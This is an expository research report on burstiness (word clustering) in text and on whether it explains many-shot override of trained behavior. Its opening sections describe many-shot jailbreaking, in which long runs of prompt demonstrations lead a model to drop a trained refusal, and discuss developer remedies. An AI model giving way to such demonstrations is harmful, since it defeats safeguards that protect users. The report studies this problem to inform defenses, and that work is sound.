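# Burstiness in Pretraining Text and Many-Shot Override of Trained Behavior

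## How a language model learns from its training text and from its prompt

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and on its prompt, the text it receives when someone uses it. The weights and the prompt usually favor the same answer, but they favor different ones when the prompt contains many examples of a behavior that the developers trained the model not to show. With enough examples, the model can adopt that behavior despite its training, an effect known as many-shot override. The best-known case is many-shot jailbreaking, in which the model helps with something harmful that it was trained to refuse.

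Natural text is bursty, which means that a word or pattern that has just occurred is far more likely than usual to occur again soon. A network trained to predict such text can lower its error by using what has just occurred as a guide to what comes next. This may also be why long runs of examples in a prompt work so well on models, but the question has not been settled.

### Tokens, probabilities and the context window

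Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, describes the basic loop: the model takes the tokens so far, predicts the next one, and repeats the step on the lengthened text. The prediction is a probability for every token that could follow. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

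P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers use the negative logarithm of the probability, called the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. A lower NLL means a more likely output. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives an NLL of about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7, and a probability of 1 in 100 gives about 4.6. The NLL of a whole answer is the sum of the NLLs of its tokens.

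A model can take only a limited amount of text into account. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. The page likens the window to a working memory, separate from the training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which had a window of 2,048 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specification page from 2026, lists a window of one million tokens. If a worked example takes 100 tokens, GPT-3 could hold about 20 examples and the newer model about 10,000. Hardly anyone could have studied very long runs of examples in 2020, because they did not fit in the window.

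### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in a huge collection of books, articles, code and web conversations. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the tokens that actually came next. The result is commonly called a base model. It continues documents, so it may continue a question with more questions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early way around this. Developers gave the base model a prompt containing fourteen sample conversations in which an "Assistant" behaved helpfully, followed by the user's request. These examples could produce a rudimentary chat assistant from a model that had not been trained to be one.

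Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into a product. *WildTrace* (2026) names three standard methods.

- **Supervised fine-tuning** continues the training on requests paired with good answers. According to *Value Drifts* (2025), it typically comes first.
- **Preference optimization** uses pairs of answers to the same request, one chosen and one rejected, and shifts the weights so that the chosen answer gains probability over the rejected one.
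- **Reinforcement learning** has the model generate its own answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The labels overlap in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a second model fitted to people's rankings of answers, and *Value Drifts* counts this technique among the preference methods. Reinforcement learning can also use scores from an automatic check, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers rewarded correct final answers and proper formatting (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*).

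Post-training can change a model a great deal while using far less compute than pretraining. According to figures Türkoğlu quotes, InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model trained on human feedback, took 4.9 units of compute for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. People who compared the outputs preferred those of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. These compute proportions are old and may not hold for current models.

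A trained disposition is a behavior that post-training has made the model's default, such as refusing a class of requests or answering in English. The second can arise by accident. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) gave models requests in many languages and counted an answer as a pass if every line was in the user's language. On six languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, the base version of Meta's Llama 2 70B passed 98.5% of the time. The post-trained version passed only 6.0% of the time because it tended to reply in English. The researchers suspected that English-centered tuning was the cause and tested this on a different base model, Cohere's Command R. Fine-tuning it on English data alone lowered its pass rate from 86.2% to 77.8%. When a tenth of the fine-tuning data was multilingual, the pass rate was 98.3%.

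### Learning in the weights and learning in the prompt

Brown and colleagues popularized the term in-context learning, which means that a model performs a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Each example is called a demonstration, or shot. A typical demonstration pairs an English sentence with its French translation. The prompt contains a series of demonstrations, usually 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments, and ends with a sentence for the model to translate. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

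*A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) formalizes learning from the prompt. The context C consists of an optional instruction and k demonstrations, (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ). For a new question x, the model scores each candidate answer y given C and x, and predicts the one with the highest score. The model's weights stay fixed and are used only to compute the scores.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, contrast in-context learning with in-weights learning, which they describe as slow learning that needs many examples and stores the results in the weights. They tested each kind separately, using labeled images of handwritten characters. To test in-context learning, they showed the network characters that had never appeared in training and assigned new labels in every sequence, so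 that only the context could supply the answer. To test in-weights learning, they asked about a character from training that was absent from the context, so the network had to rely on its weights.

Neither test covers the case where the two sources disagree. Suppose post-training made English a model's default, and a prompt contains 100 questions in English, each answered in French, followed by another question in English. The prompt has no instruction to use French. The trained disposition favors an English answer, while the demonstrations favor a French one. If the model answers in French, this is a harmless case of many-shot override. The weights don't change, so the model will return to English in a new conversation without the demonstrations. In-weights learning still supplies much of the French answer, including its vocabulary and facts.

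The example also shows why researchers use NLL, which can reveal changes that are hard to see in the outputs. Suppose the chance of a French answer is 1 in 10,000 with no demonstrations and 1 in 100 after ten of them (both numbers are invented). Someone reading the outputs would notice almost no change, since 99 out of 100 answers would still be in English, but the NLL of the French answer would have fallen from 9.2 to 4.6.

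Marchisio and colleagues accidentally ran a similar experiment. They added one demonstration, in a language other than the user's, to the prompt of the post-trained Command R, hoping to reduce language errors. Its pass rate fell from 98.6% to 68.3%, but the base version's rose from 85.3% to 94.1% with one such demonstration. A likely reason for the difference is that a single question and answer in, say, Korean fits the rule "answer in Korean" and the rule "answer in the language of the question" equally well.

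### Ability and deference

A model's ability to use context is its ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt and apply it. Its deference to context is how far its output follows the prompt when the prompt conflicts with its trained behavior. "Deference" here refers to a measured tendency and doesn't imply an attitude. An English answer to question 101 could come from a model that failed to pick up the pattern, or from one that picked it up but answered in English anyway. Asking the model at the end of the same prompt which language the earlier answers were in would help distinguish these cases.

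Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, measured both. They tested ability by replacing meaningful labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar", so that training gave the model no reason to prefer either pairing of labels with inputs. They tested deference by swapping the meaningful labels, so that glowing reviews were labeled "negative". They then compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. Tuning improved the learning of arbitrary labels, by 9.6% in the smallest model. With every label swapped, a model that followed the prompt perfectly would score 0% against the original answers. An untuned PaLM model scored as low as 31%, while the tuned models never scored below chance. Tuning had therefore increased ability while reducing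 deference in the same models. These are old systems, but their results show that a finding of "better in-context learning" is not by itself evidence about override.

A model can also abandon its default behavior without following the prompt. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the swapped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using up to eight demonstrations. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, classified movie reviews with 90.4% accuracy when it had no demonstrations. With eight swapped demonstrations, its accuracy fell to 47.4%, and 52.6% of its answers matched the swapped labels. Both figures are close to chance, so the model had stopped reliably giving the true labels but had not learned to give the swapped ones. The paper's headline result, a "semantic override rate" that stayed at exactly zero, is uninformative because the rate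 counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped label. These labels always differ, so the rate would be zero for any model.

Researchers also study how far models defer to the prompt on matters of fact. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the term context-memory conflict for a prompt that contradicts what the weights store. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) inserted false statements into prompts, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, and recorded how often three small base models and their instruction-tuned versions followed them. When the false claim was one bare sentence, the base models followed it 65% to 87% of the time and the tuned models 22% to 37%. When a short, coherent passage made the same claim, the base models followed it at least 98% of the time and the tuned models at least 88%. A model's deference therefore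 varies with how the prompt presents the conflicting material, and a figure from one kind of conflict may not apply to another, such as the conflict between a trained refusal and a hundred demonstrations.

Deferring to the prompt can also be the right behavior. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the same contextual information can help or harm, depending on whether the task calls for answers from the supplied text or from stored knowledge. Someone who asks for a summary of a novel wants the model to stick to the novel, and the person who wrote 100 French answers may want the next one in French too.

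### What depends on the answer

The question is whether clustering and repetition in pretraining text determine how strongly a model follows its prompt, and whether they make that tendency strong enough for a long run of demonstrations to override trained behavior.

If they do, developers could change the pretraining text itself. Dong and colleagues describe two projects that rearranged pretraining collections to place related texts together and so strengthen in-context learning, and Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories of well-behaved AI to the training data. If the text does not set the strength of deference, the remedy has to come from post-training or from deployment, where an operator can screen prompts or limit their length.

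The choice matters in practice because an operator can add a screen at any time, whereas changing the training text means repeating pretraining, which is expensive. Curation is also risky because ability and deference may come from the same features of the text. A developer who reduced repetition to weaken deference could also make the model worse at using its prompt.

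## What burstiness is and how it is measured in text

Burstiness is one kind of repetition, in which an item, once it has occurred, recurs sooner than its overall frequency predicts. Every measure of burstiness therefore starts from a model of text in which words do not cluster.

### Words scattered at random

The usual picture is a bag of words. Each word of a document comes out of the bag independently, so earlier words carry no information about later ones. If a word occurs f times in D documents of similar length, it occurs θ = f/D times per document on average. The chance of finding it exactly k times in a given document then follows, very nearly, the Poisson distribution:

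P(k) = e^(−θ) · θ^k / k!

The chance that a document doesn't contain the word is e^(−θ), so about D · (1 − e^(−θ)) documents should contain it. Church and Gale (1995), in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, compared this prediction with 85,432 Associated Press stories from 1989. "Somewhat" occurred 1,013 times and appeared in 979 stories, close to the predicted 1,007 or so. "Boycott" occurred 1,009 times and should have appeared in 1,003 stories, but its occurrences were bunched into only 676.

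These two words are typical. Church and Gale looked at 53 words that each occurred between 1,000 and 1,020 times that year. All 53 appeared in fewer stories than the baseline predicts, ranging from 435 stories for "governors" to 986 for "noting". The differences also persist over time. Search engines often express document frequency as −log₂(df/D), where df is the number of documents containing the word and D is the total number of documents. The 1989 values correlated at 0.80 with the 1988 values and at 0.48 with the 1992 values.

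Document frequency is easy to compute, but it counts only how many documents contain a word. A word that occurs twenty times across ten stories has a document frequency of ten whether it appears twice in each story or eleven times in one story and once in each of the others. Uneven story lengths also lower document frequency somewhat, because long stories contain more occurrences of every word.

### The chance of a second mention

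Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured repetition more directly. He cut each document in half and asked how often a word appeared in the second half, given that it had appeared in the first. He called this probability adaptation. For "hostages" in the Associated Press stories of 1990, the counts of documents were:

| | In the second half | Not in the second half |
|---|---|---|
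| **In the first half** | 638 | 505 |
| **Not in the first half** | 557 | 76,787 |

Of all 78,487 stories, 638 + 557 = 1,195 had "hostages" in the second half, so the prior, the probability before looking at the first half, was about 0.015. Of the 1,143 stories with the word in the first half, 638 had it again in the second, so adaptation was 638/1,143, or about 0.56, which is about 37 times the prior. When the first half lacked the word, the probability was only 557/77,344, or about 0.007. If the halves had been independent, about 17 stories would have had the word in both, instead of 638.

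Church restates the result in the paper's subtitle: the chance of two Noriegas is "closer to p/2 than p²". Here p is the probability that a story mentions Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama whom American forces captured in January 1990, in the half that Church was predicting. That probability was about 0.6%. If mentions were independent, the chance of two would be about p², or 1 in 28,000. Church estimated it at 0.75p, or about 1 in 220.

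Common words do not adapt more than rare ones, as the figures for 1990 show:

| Word | Prior | Adaptation | If absent from the first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristide | 0.0006 | 0.90 | 0.0002 |
| Noriega | 0.0079 | 0.71 | 0.0026 |
| Kennedy | 0.012 | 0.27 | 0.0091 |
| except | 0.016 | 0.049 | 0.016 |
| John | 0.068 | 0.18 | 0.059 |

"John" was more than 100 times as common as "Aristide", the surname of a Haitian politician, but five times less likely to recur. Across the whole vocabulary, Church found that the probability of a first mention depended strongly on a word's frequency, while the probability of a second mention hardly depended on it. Under the Poisson baseline, by contrast, a rare word's chance of a second mention, given a first, is about θ/2, so a word ten times rarer should be ten times less likely to recur.

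A likely explanation is that a surname's frequency mostly reflects how many stories concern that person. Once a story has mentioned Aristide, it is probably one of those stories, however rare they are. Whether the name appears again then depends on how writers use it within a story. They repeat a surname because it identifies the subject, and they have less reason to repeat "except". This also explains why "Kennedy" adapts more than five times as strongly as "except" at a similar frequency.

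The result does not depend much on where the document is cut. When Church moved the cut anywhere from 5% to 95% of the way through, adaptation changed by roughly a factor of two. He also estimated adaptation without a cut, as df₂/df₁, the number of documents with at least two occurrences divided by the number with at least one. This estimate was usually well within a factor of two of the first. The chance of a third mention given two can be estimated the same way, as df₃/df₂, and it also depended little on frequency.

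Related words also become more likely, but by much less. Church tested this with words that were missing from the first half of a story but present in similar stories. In stories from 1991, "peace" appeared in the second half 50% of the time if it had appeared in the first half, 6% of the time if it had appeared only in similar stories, and 0.9% of the time otherwise.

Predictions based on these rates beat predictions based on overall document frequency by an average of 0.75 bits per distinct word per document. They did worst on round-ups of the day's news, whose second half seldom has the same subject as the first, and on pairs of stories that a transmission error had joined. Adaptation is thus an average over documents that stay on their subject and documents that do not. It also treats a word that recurs once in the second half the same as one that recurs twenty times.

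### Models of how often a word occurs in a document

A full model gives a probability to every count, not just to a second mention. The simplest way to fix the Poisson baseline is to let a word's rate vary between documents. For example, in the Brown Corpus, a collection of 500 American texts, Church found many press and fiction documents with more than 15 occurrences of "said" and scholarly documents with hardly any.

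Church and Gale (1995), in *Poisson mixtures*, therefore averaged Poisson distributions over a range of rates, where φ(θ) describes how common each rate is:

P(k) = ∫ φ(θ) · e^(−θ) · θ^k / k! dθ

The spread of rates represents everything that varies between documents, such as topic, author and genre. If the rates follow a Gamma distribution φ, which covers positive numbers and can take many shapes, the word's counts follow a negative binomial distribution. A Poisson count with mean m has variance m, but a negative binomial count with the same mean has variance m + m²/c. The smaller c is, the more the word is concentrated in a few documents. This mixture of Poissons fitted news text better than a single Poisson did.

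Slava Katz, who published on the subject in 1996, proposed a mixture that is especially easy to interpret. As Church and Gale describe it, only a share s of documents has any chance of containing the word. The rates in those documents follow an exponential distribution with mean r. For k of at least 1, the probability of k occurrences is

P(k) = s/(1 + r) · (r/(1 + r))^k

Adding up the terms gives a probability of s · r/(1 + r) for at least one occurrence and s · (r/(1 + r))² for at least two. Dividing the second by the first gives the adaptation, r/(1 + r), which does not depend on s. Two words can therefore have the same adaptation even if one is a hundred times as frequent as the other because its topic is a hundred times as common. Church later found this pattern.

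The 1989 counts for "boycott" give r ≈ 0.49 and s ≈ 0.024, so its adaptation is about 0.33. The adaptation for "somewhat" is about 0.03, and the Poisson baseline for both words is about 0.006. Even "somewhat" therefore repeats several times as often as chance predicts. Katz's formula also gives each mention after the first the same probability, given the mention before it. This is convenient but may not hold for every word.

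These models handle one word at a time. Madsen, Kauchak and Elkan (2005), in *Modeling Word Burstiness Using the Dirichlet Distribution*, modeled the whole vocabulary together. In their Dirichlet compound multinomial, each document first receives its own set of word probabilities, drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, and its words then come from that set. Each word w has a parameter α_w. If A is the sum of these parameters and word w occurs x_w times in a document of n words, the probability of the document's counts is

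P(x) = n!/∏ x_w! · Γ(A)/Γ(A + n) · ∏ Γ(α_w + x_w)/Γ(α_w)

Here ∏ is a product over the vocabulary and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers between the integers.

The formula describes draws from an urn that starts with α_w balls for each word (fractions are allowed), where every ball drawn goes back with one more of the same kind. After n draws, the probability that the next word is w is (α_w + x_w)/(A + n). Smaller parameters make the text burstier because each occurrence of a word raises its probability more. Suppose α_w is 0.01 and A is 100, so the word's starting probability is 1 in 10,000. If the word occurs once in the first 100 words, its probability rises to about 1 in 200. If every parameter is 100 times larger, the starting probability is the same, but a single occurrence raises it only to about 1 in 5,000.

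Madsen and colleagues tested the model on about 19,000 messages from 20 online discussion groups, after removing the 500 most common words. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per word. Perplexity was 2,609 for their model and 5,311 for one with fixed word probabilities, which means their model's NLL was about 0.7 lower per word. Common words behaved much as independent draws predict. The improvement came from the rest of the vocabulary, so removing the most common words favors the model.

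The model has only one more free parameter than independent draws, the overall size of the α values, so it cannot set each word's burstiness separately. It would predict that "Kennedy" and "except" are about equally bursty because they are about equally frequent, but Church's table shows that their burstiness differs.

The urn and the document-specific probabilities are also two descriptions of the same formula, so we can't tell from word counts alone whether a word's occurrence makes it more likely to return, as in the urn, or only reveals what kind of document this is.

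### Distances between occurrences

Counts per document ignore where the words stand. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond word frequency*, instead measured the number of words from each use of a word to the next. Their main source was an online discussion group about evolution and creationism, with about 200 million words written between 1986 and 2008. If words fell at random, the distances would follow an exponential distribution. A Weibull distribution, or stretched exponential, fitted much better. In it, the probability that a distance is longer than τ is

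F(τ) = e^(−a·τ^β)

The exponent β equals 1 for random placement, and lower values mean more clustering. The constant a adjusts the curve to the word's overall frequency.

"Theory" and "also" were equally frequent in the discussion group, each occurring about once every 820 words on average. The exponent was 0.46 for "theory" and 0.85 for "also". According to the fitted curves, about 43% of the distances between uses of "theory" are shorter than 100 words, compared with 16% for "also" and 11% under random placement. Long gaps are more common too, with about 6% of the distances for "theory" exceeding four times the average, compared with 2% under random placement.

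The exponent also describes how the effect of one occurrence fades. The chance of seeing the word again t words after its last use is proportional to t^(β−1). When the distance grows tenfold, this chance falls to 29% of its earlier value for "theory" and to 71% for "also". For a randomly placed word, it stays the same.

Altmann and colleagues fitted an exponent to each of 2,128 words and obtained values from about 0.2 to 0.9. They sorted the words into classes by meaning, from names of things ("Darwin") through ordinary nouns and simple verbs to logical and modifying words ("supposedly"). A word's class accounted for 32% of the variance in the exponent, and its frequency accounted for 26%. Frequency thus mattered more than in Church's news stories, though the two studies measured different things and Altmann's included only words with more than 10,000 occurrences.

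Short distances tend to follow short ones, although the model assumes that each distance is independent of the one before. The correlation was usually below 0.2 but faded slowly. The curve also fits poorly at distances below about 50 words, where grammar and the local flow of discussion dominate.

A simpler summary needs no fitted curve. If μ is the average distance between occurrences and σ the standard deviation of the distances, then

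B = (σ − μ)/(σ + μ)

The index, B, is −1 for perfectly regular spacing and 0 for random placement, and it approaches 1 for extreme clustering. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) credits it to Kwang-Il Goh and Albert-László Barabási, physicists who wanted a common scale for emails, earthquakes and heartbeats. The curves that Altmann and colleagues fitted correspond to a B of about 0.43 for "theory" and 0.08 for "also".

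One of B's two weaknesses for text is that it runs low for words with few occurrences. According to *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024), the standard deviation of the distances between n events can reach only about √(n − 1) times their mean, so ten events cannot give a B much above 0.5. A word that occurs three times has only two distances, whose standard deviation cannot exceed their mean, so B cannot be positive however closely the occurrences cluster. *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* (2016) proposed a corrected index for this reason.

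The other weakness of B is that it does not depend on the order of the distances. The sequences 2, 2, 2, 20, 20, 20 and 2, 20, 2, 20, 2, 20 have the same B, although the first looks much more clustered. *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems* (Goh and Barabási, 2008) therefore pairs burstiness with a memory coefficient, the correlation between each distance and the next.

In the preprint of that paper, Goh and Barabási measured the distances between repeated letters, not words, in texts such as *David Copperfield*, and got values almost exactly at zero on both measures. This doesn't show that language isn't bursty. When a novelist turns to a new subject, the names and nouns change, but the letter "e" appears about as often as before. Measured burstiness therefore depends on the unit as much as on the formula.

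### Skew, copies, topics and long-range correlation

Several other properties of text resemble burstiness and often occur together with it. A small invented text can separate them. Suppose a birdwatcher writes down six sightings a day for four days, and each day counts as one document. Here are two versions of the log:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spread** | gull wren gull heron gull wren | gull wren gull heron gull owl | gull owl gull heron gull wren | gull wren gull heron gull wren |
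| **Bunched** | gull wren gull wren gull gull | heron heron gull heron heron gull | gull owl gull wren gull wren | gull wren gull owl wren gull |

Both logs contain 12 gulls, 6 wrens, 4 herons and 2 owls. This is close to Zipf's law, the rule that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. Zipfian skew depends only on the word frequencies, so it is the same in both logs, but the burstiness of "heron" differs. In the spread log, no day has more than one heron, so df₂/df₁ is 0, while in the bunched log all four herons appear on one day, so the ratio is 1.

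**Duplication** means the same document appears several times in the corpus. Photocopying the spread log doubles the number of herons and the number of days, but there is still one heron per day, so the ratio stays at 0. Copies add to within-document repetition only when two of them land in the same document or training window. That window would then repeat the whole day in the same order, not just the heron.

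**Topicality** means that a document keeps to a subject. A topical document need not repeat any words. For example, a birdwatcher's list from a day at a marsh might read "heron coot teal snipe bittern rail". Words can also cluster more closely than the topic explains. If the birdwatcher sees four herons within a minute during a long day at the marsh, the setting explains why there are more herons than usual, but not why they appear so close together. Spreading the herons over the whole day would change the distances between them but not the count per document.

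**Long-range correlation** means that a measurable property of the text at one point is related to the same property far away. Suppose one day's list begins "kingfisher woodpecker sandpiper goldfinch" and ends "wren teal coot owl". Word lengths are strongly related across the whole list, but no bird appears twice, so the list is not bursty. Text can also be bursty without long-range correlation. If a log always names each bird twice in a row, with the pairs in random order, it is bursty over one step and has no correlation beyond it.

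Real text usually has all of these properties, so when it affects a model, researchers can't tell from the effect alone which property caused it. To isolate burstiness, they have to hold the others fixed. Shuffling the words of a corpus, for instance, destroys the clustering and keeps the Zipfian skew, but it also destroys topics and grammar.

### Recent measurements of speech and meaning

In *Statistical laws and linguistics differ in naturalistic video and fictional conversations*, Fehr, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) extended the measurements to speech. They computed B and the memory coefficient for 1,655 video conversations between strangers, for dialogue from films, and for the novels *Frankenstein*, *Pride and Prejudice* and *Moby Dick*. The novels had a B of about −0.09 and a memory coefficient of about 0.35. The video conversations had a similar B and a lower memory coefficient,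 as did the film dialogue when each film's scenes were joined.

The negative B values probably result from the limit on B for small samples, since most of the different words in a novel occur only a few times. The lowest values fit this explanation, as they came from single film scenes, which average only 156 words. Taken literally, a negative B would mean that words are spaced more regularly than chance, which contradicts Church's and Altmann's data. The figures may still be useful for comparing texts of similar length, but they are weak evidence on whether speech is bursty.

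Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026) tested whether meanings cluster in 28 books, including the same three novels, and reached the opposite result in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*. They dropped the 100 most common words and the rarest ones, and represented each remaining word by a word embedding, a list of 300 numbers that is similar for words used in similar contexts. For each book, they found the 20 directions along which these lists varied most. One direction in *War and Peace* has "regiment", "infantry" and "cavalry" at one end and "really", "yourself" and "feel" at the other.

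A word counted as an event if it fell in the top 5% along a direction, so "regiment" and "cavalry" could belong to the same burst. Degli Esposti and Montemurro divided the standard deviation of the distances between events by their mean. Random placement gives a ratio of √0.95, or about 0.975. The books averaged 1.22, about 26% above shuffled versions, and exceeded the shuffled versions in all 560 combinations of book and direction. The excess ranged from 15% in *Wuthering Heights* to 44% in Alfred Russel Wallace's *Island Life*. It was larger in the eight non-fiction books than in the twenty novels, perhaps because non-fiction often takes one subject per chapter. Even the shortest book had about 1,100 events per direction, so small samples were not a problem.

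The study also shows that Zipfian skew and long-range correlation in frequency ranks are not enough to produce burstiness. Degli Esposti and Montemurro reordered each book's words to preserve this correlation without grouping words by meaning. The word frequencies, and hence the skew, were unchanged. The reordered books were no burstier than fully shuffled ones. In a stricter test that matched the correlation on the filtered text instead, only about 2.4% of the excess burstiness returned.

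Part of the semantic burstiness in the study is ordinary word burstiness, because each repetition of a word counts as an event, and "regiment" occurs 227 times in *War and Peace*. The study therefore does not show that meanings cluster independently of words. Church's figures for "peace" suggest that the effect of repetition could be large, since a related context raised the word's probability far less than an earlier use of the word did.

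### From news and novels to pretraining text

Language models learn from a wider range of text than news stories, discussion groups, novels and conversations. In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) reported that a continuous sequence of natural language contains many exact copies of tokens, the units a language model reads, and of n-grams, which are runs of n tokens.

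To measure burstiness, the number of copies must be compared with the number expected by chance. A token that makes up one in a thousand of all tokens should occur about twice in every 2,000 even if the order is random. Repeats of longer runs are stronger evidence of burstiness because few of them would occur by chance. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also measures natural text, distinguishing how often a token repeats from how reliably the same token follows it. Experiments that train small networks on "bursty sequences" use a cruder definition, in which a sequence usually counts as bursty if the item in question has already appeared in it.

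Words in computer code probably cluster strongly. A programmer who names a variable normally uses that name again, often many times within a few lines and never in another file. The name would then have a low prior and a very high adaptation, like "Aristide". This is a guess based on how people write programs, and the figures for news don't test it. An easy test would be to compute Church's ratio df₂/df₁ on code, counting files instead of stories.

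Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents from a training corpus, doesn't necessarily make the text less bursty. Deleting extra copies of a document doesn't change the clustering of words within the remaining copy, but it can move the corpus average in either direction. Average adaptation falls if the deleted pages were mostly repetitive product listings and rises if they were mostly short notices in which hardly any word occurs twice.

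People who build detectors for model-written text often describe such text as low in burstiness, but they use the word in a different sense from this report. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) explains that in their field it refers to variation in sentence length and structure, not to how words recur. An article can have sentences of very even length and still mention the same surname in every one. To learn whether model-written text makes a training corpus more or less bursty in the sense used here, researchers would have to compare word recurrence in human and model documents of the same kind and length.

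## Why clustered text rewards a predictor for trusting its context

In pretraining, a network minimizes average NLL by giving each possible next token its true probability given the text so far. In bursty text, that probability depends strongly on what has already occurred. The Dirichlet model shows how strongly, and therefore how much weight a good predictor should put on its context.

### The best prediction in bursty text

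In the Dirichlet model of Madsen and colleagues, each document has its own word probabilities, and its words are drawn independently from them. Let p be a word's average probability across documents, and s, the concentration, be the sum of all the Dirichlet parameters (written A in the urn formula). When s is smaller, documents differ more and the text is burstier.

Let θ be the word's probability in one particular document. Before any of the document is known, the density of θ is proportional to

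θ^(sp − 1) · (1 − θ)^(s(1 − p) − 1)

If the word then occurs c times in the first n draws, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by θ^c · (1 − θ)^(n − c), the probability of those draws given θ. The result has the same form, with sp + c in place of sp and s(1 − p) + n − c in place of s(1 − p). Its mean, the probability that the next word is the one in question, is the urn formula in this notation:

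P = (sp + c)/(s + n)

No other prediction has a lower expected NLL on such text. The formula is also a weighted average:

P = s/(s + n) · p + n/(s + n) · c/n

The prediction is a weighted average of the word's overall frequency and its frequency in the context. The context has weight n/(n + s), so it should count for more in burstier text, where s is smaller. MacKay and Peto (1995), in *A hierarchical Dirichlet language model*, used a model of this family and found that its predictions resembled smoothing, the common practice of blending sparse word counts with broader averages.

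Suppose the first word of a document has p = 0.001. If s = 1, the text is bursty, and the chance that the same word comes next is about 0.5. A predictor that assigns it 0.5 has an expected NLL of 0.69 on whether the word recurs, compared with 3.46 for one that stays at 0.001. If s = 1,000, the text has almost no bursts, and the chance is only 0.002. Staying at 0.001 then gives an expected NLL of 0.015, while assigning 0.5 still gives 0.69. Training therefore rewards copying when the text is bursty and penalizes it otherwise.

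The difference persists over long runs. Here the same word fills all n draws:

| Draws, all the same word | Probability, s = 1 | NLL, s = 1 | Probability, s = 1,000 | NLL, s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.002 | 6.2 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.06 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 64,000 | 0.99998 | 0.00002 | 0.98 | 0.015 |

Reaching any given probability takes exactly 1,000 times as many draws with s = 1,000 as with s = 1. A rare outcome reaches even odds after about s occurrences in a row.

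When c = n, the probability is 1 − s(1 − p)/(s + n). For n far above s, the NLL is therefore roughly

s(1 − p)/n

In the tail of the curve, ten times as many occurrences cut the NLL to a tenth, whatever the value of s. Burstiness in this model therefore sets the height of the tail but not its exponent, which is always 1. Before the tail, the apparent exponent is smaller. With s = 1,000, for example, it is about 0.4 between 64 and 256 occurrences, where the NLL falls from 2.8 to 1.6. Comparing the formula with the power laws measured on real models therefore requires checking which part of the curve the measurements cover.

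### When order matters

The formula uses only counts, so it treats the draws as exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Real text is not exchangeable, since Altmann and colleagues found that a word's chance of returning falls with the distance from its last use. *Modelling Word-Pair Relations in a Category-Based Language Model* (Niesler and Woodland, 1997) reports a similar decline for pairs of related words. The second word's probability within its category fell exponentially toward a constant as its distance from the first grew. A good predictor of text should therefore give recent words more weight than old ones.

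Language models seem to do this even with coin flips. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave open models sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. They fitted a version of the formula that multiplies the old counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip. A γ of 1 means no forgetting, but the best fits ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, γ was 0.88, so the counts never total much more than eight flips. Some of this apparent forgetting could be a sensible response to the switch, which the fit can't distinguish from a fixed habit of discounting.

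Forgetting old occurrences at this rate would keep the NLL from following a power law. If the overall frequency keeps its full weight, then with s = 1 and p = 0.001 the probability levels off at about 0.89 and the NLL at about 0.11, however long the run. In Gupta's version the prior fades too, so an unbroken run of heads would lower the NLL exponentially.

### Documents that differ in how much they repeat

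Using a single value of s is also too simple. The surnames Church studied recur within a document far more than "except", a word of similar frequency, and a product listing repeats more than an essay. When s varies between documents, a good predictor also has to infer s from the context.

A small share of repetitive documents can have a large effect. Suppose 1% of documents are repetitive, with s = 1, and the rest have s = 1,000. If a word with p = 0.001 fills the first three places of a document, the odds are about 560 to 1 that the document is one of the repetitive ones, so the chance of a fourth occurrence is about 0.75. If every document had s = 1,000, that chance would be 0.004. For long runs, a corpus's average burstiness may matter less than whether it contains some very repetitive documents.

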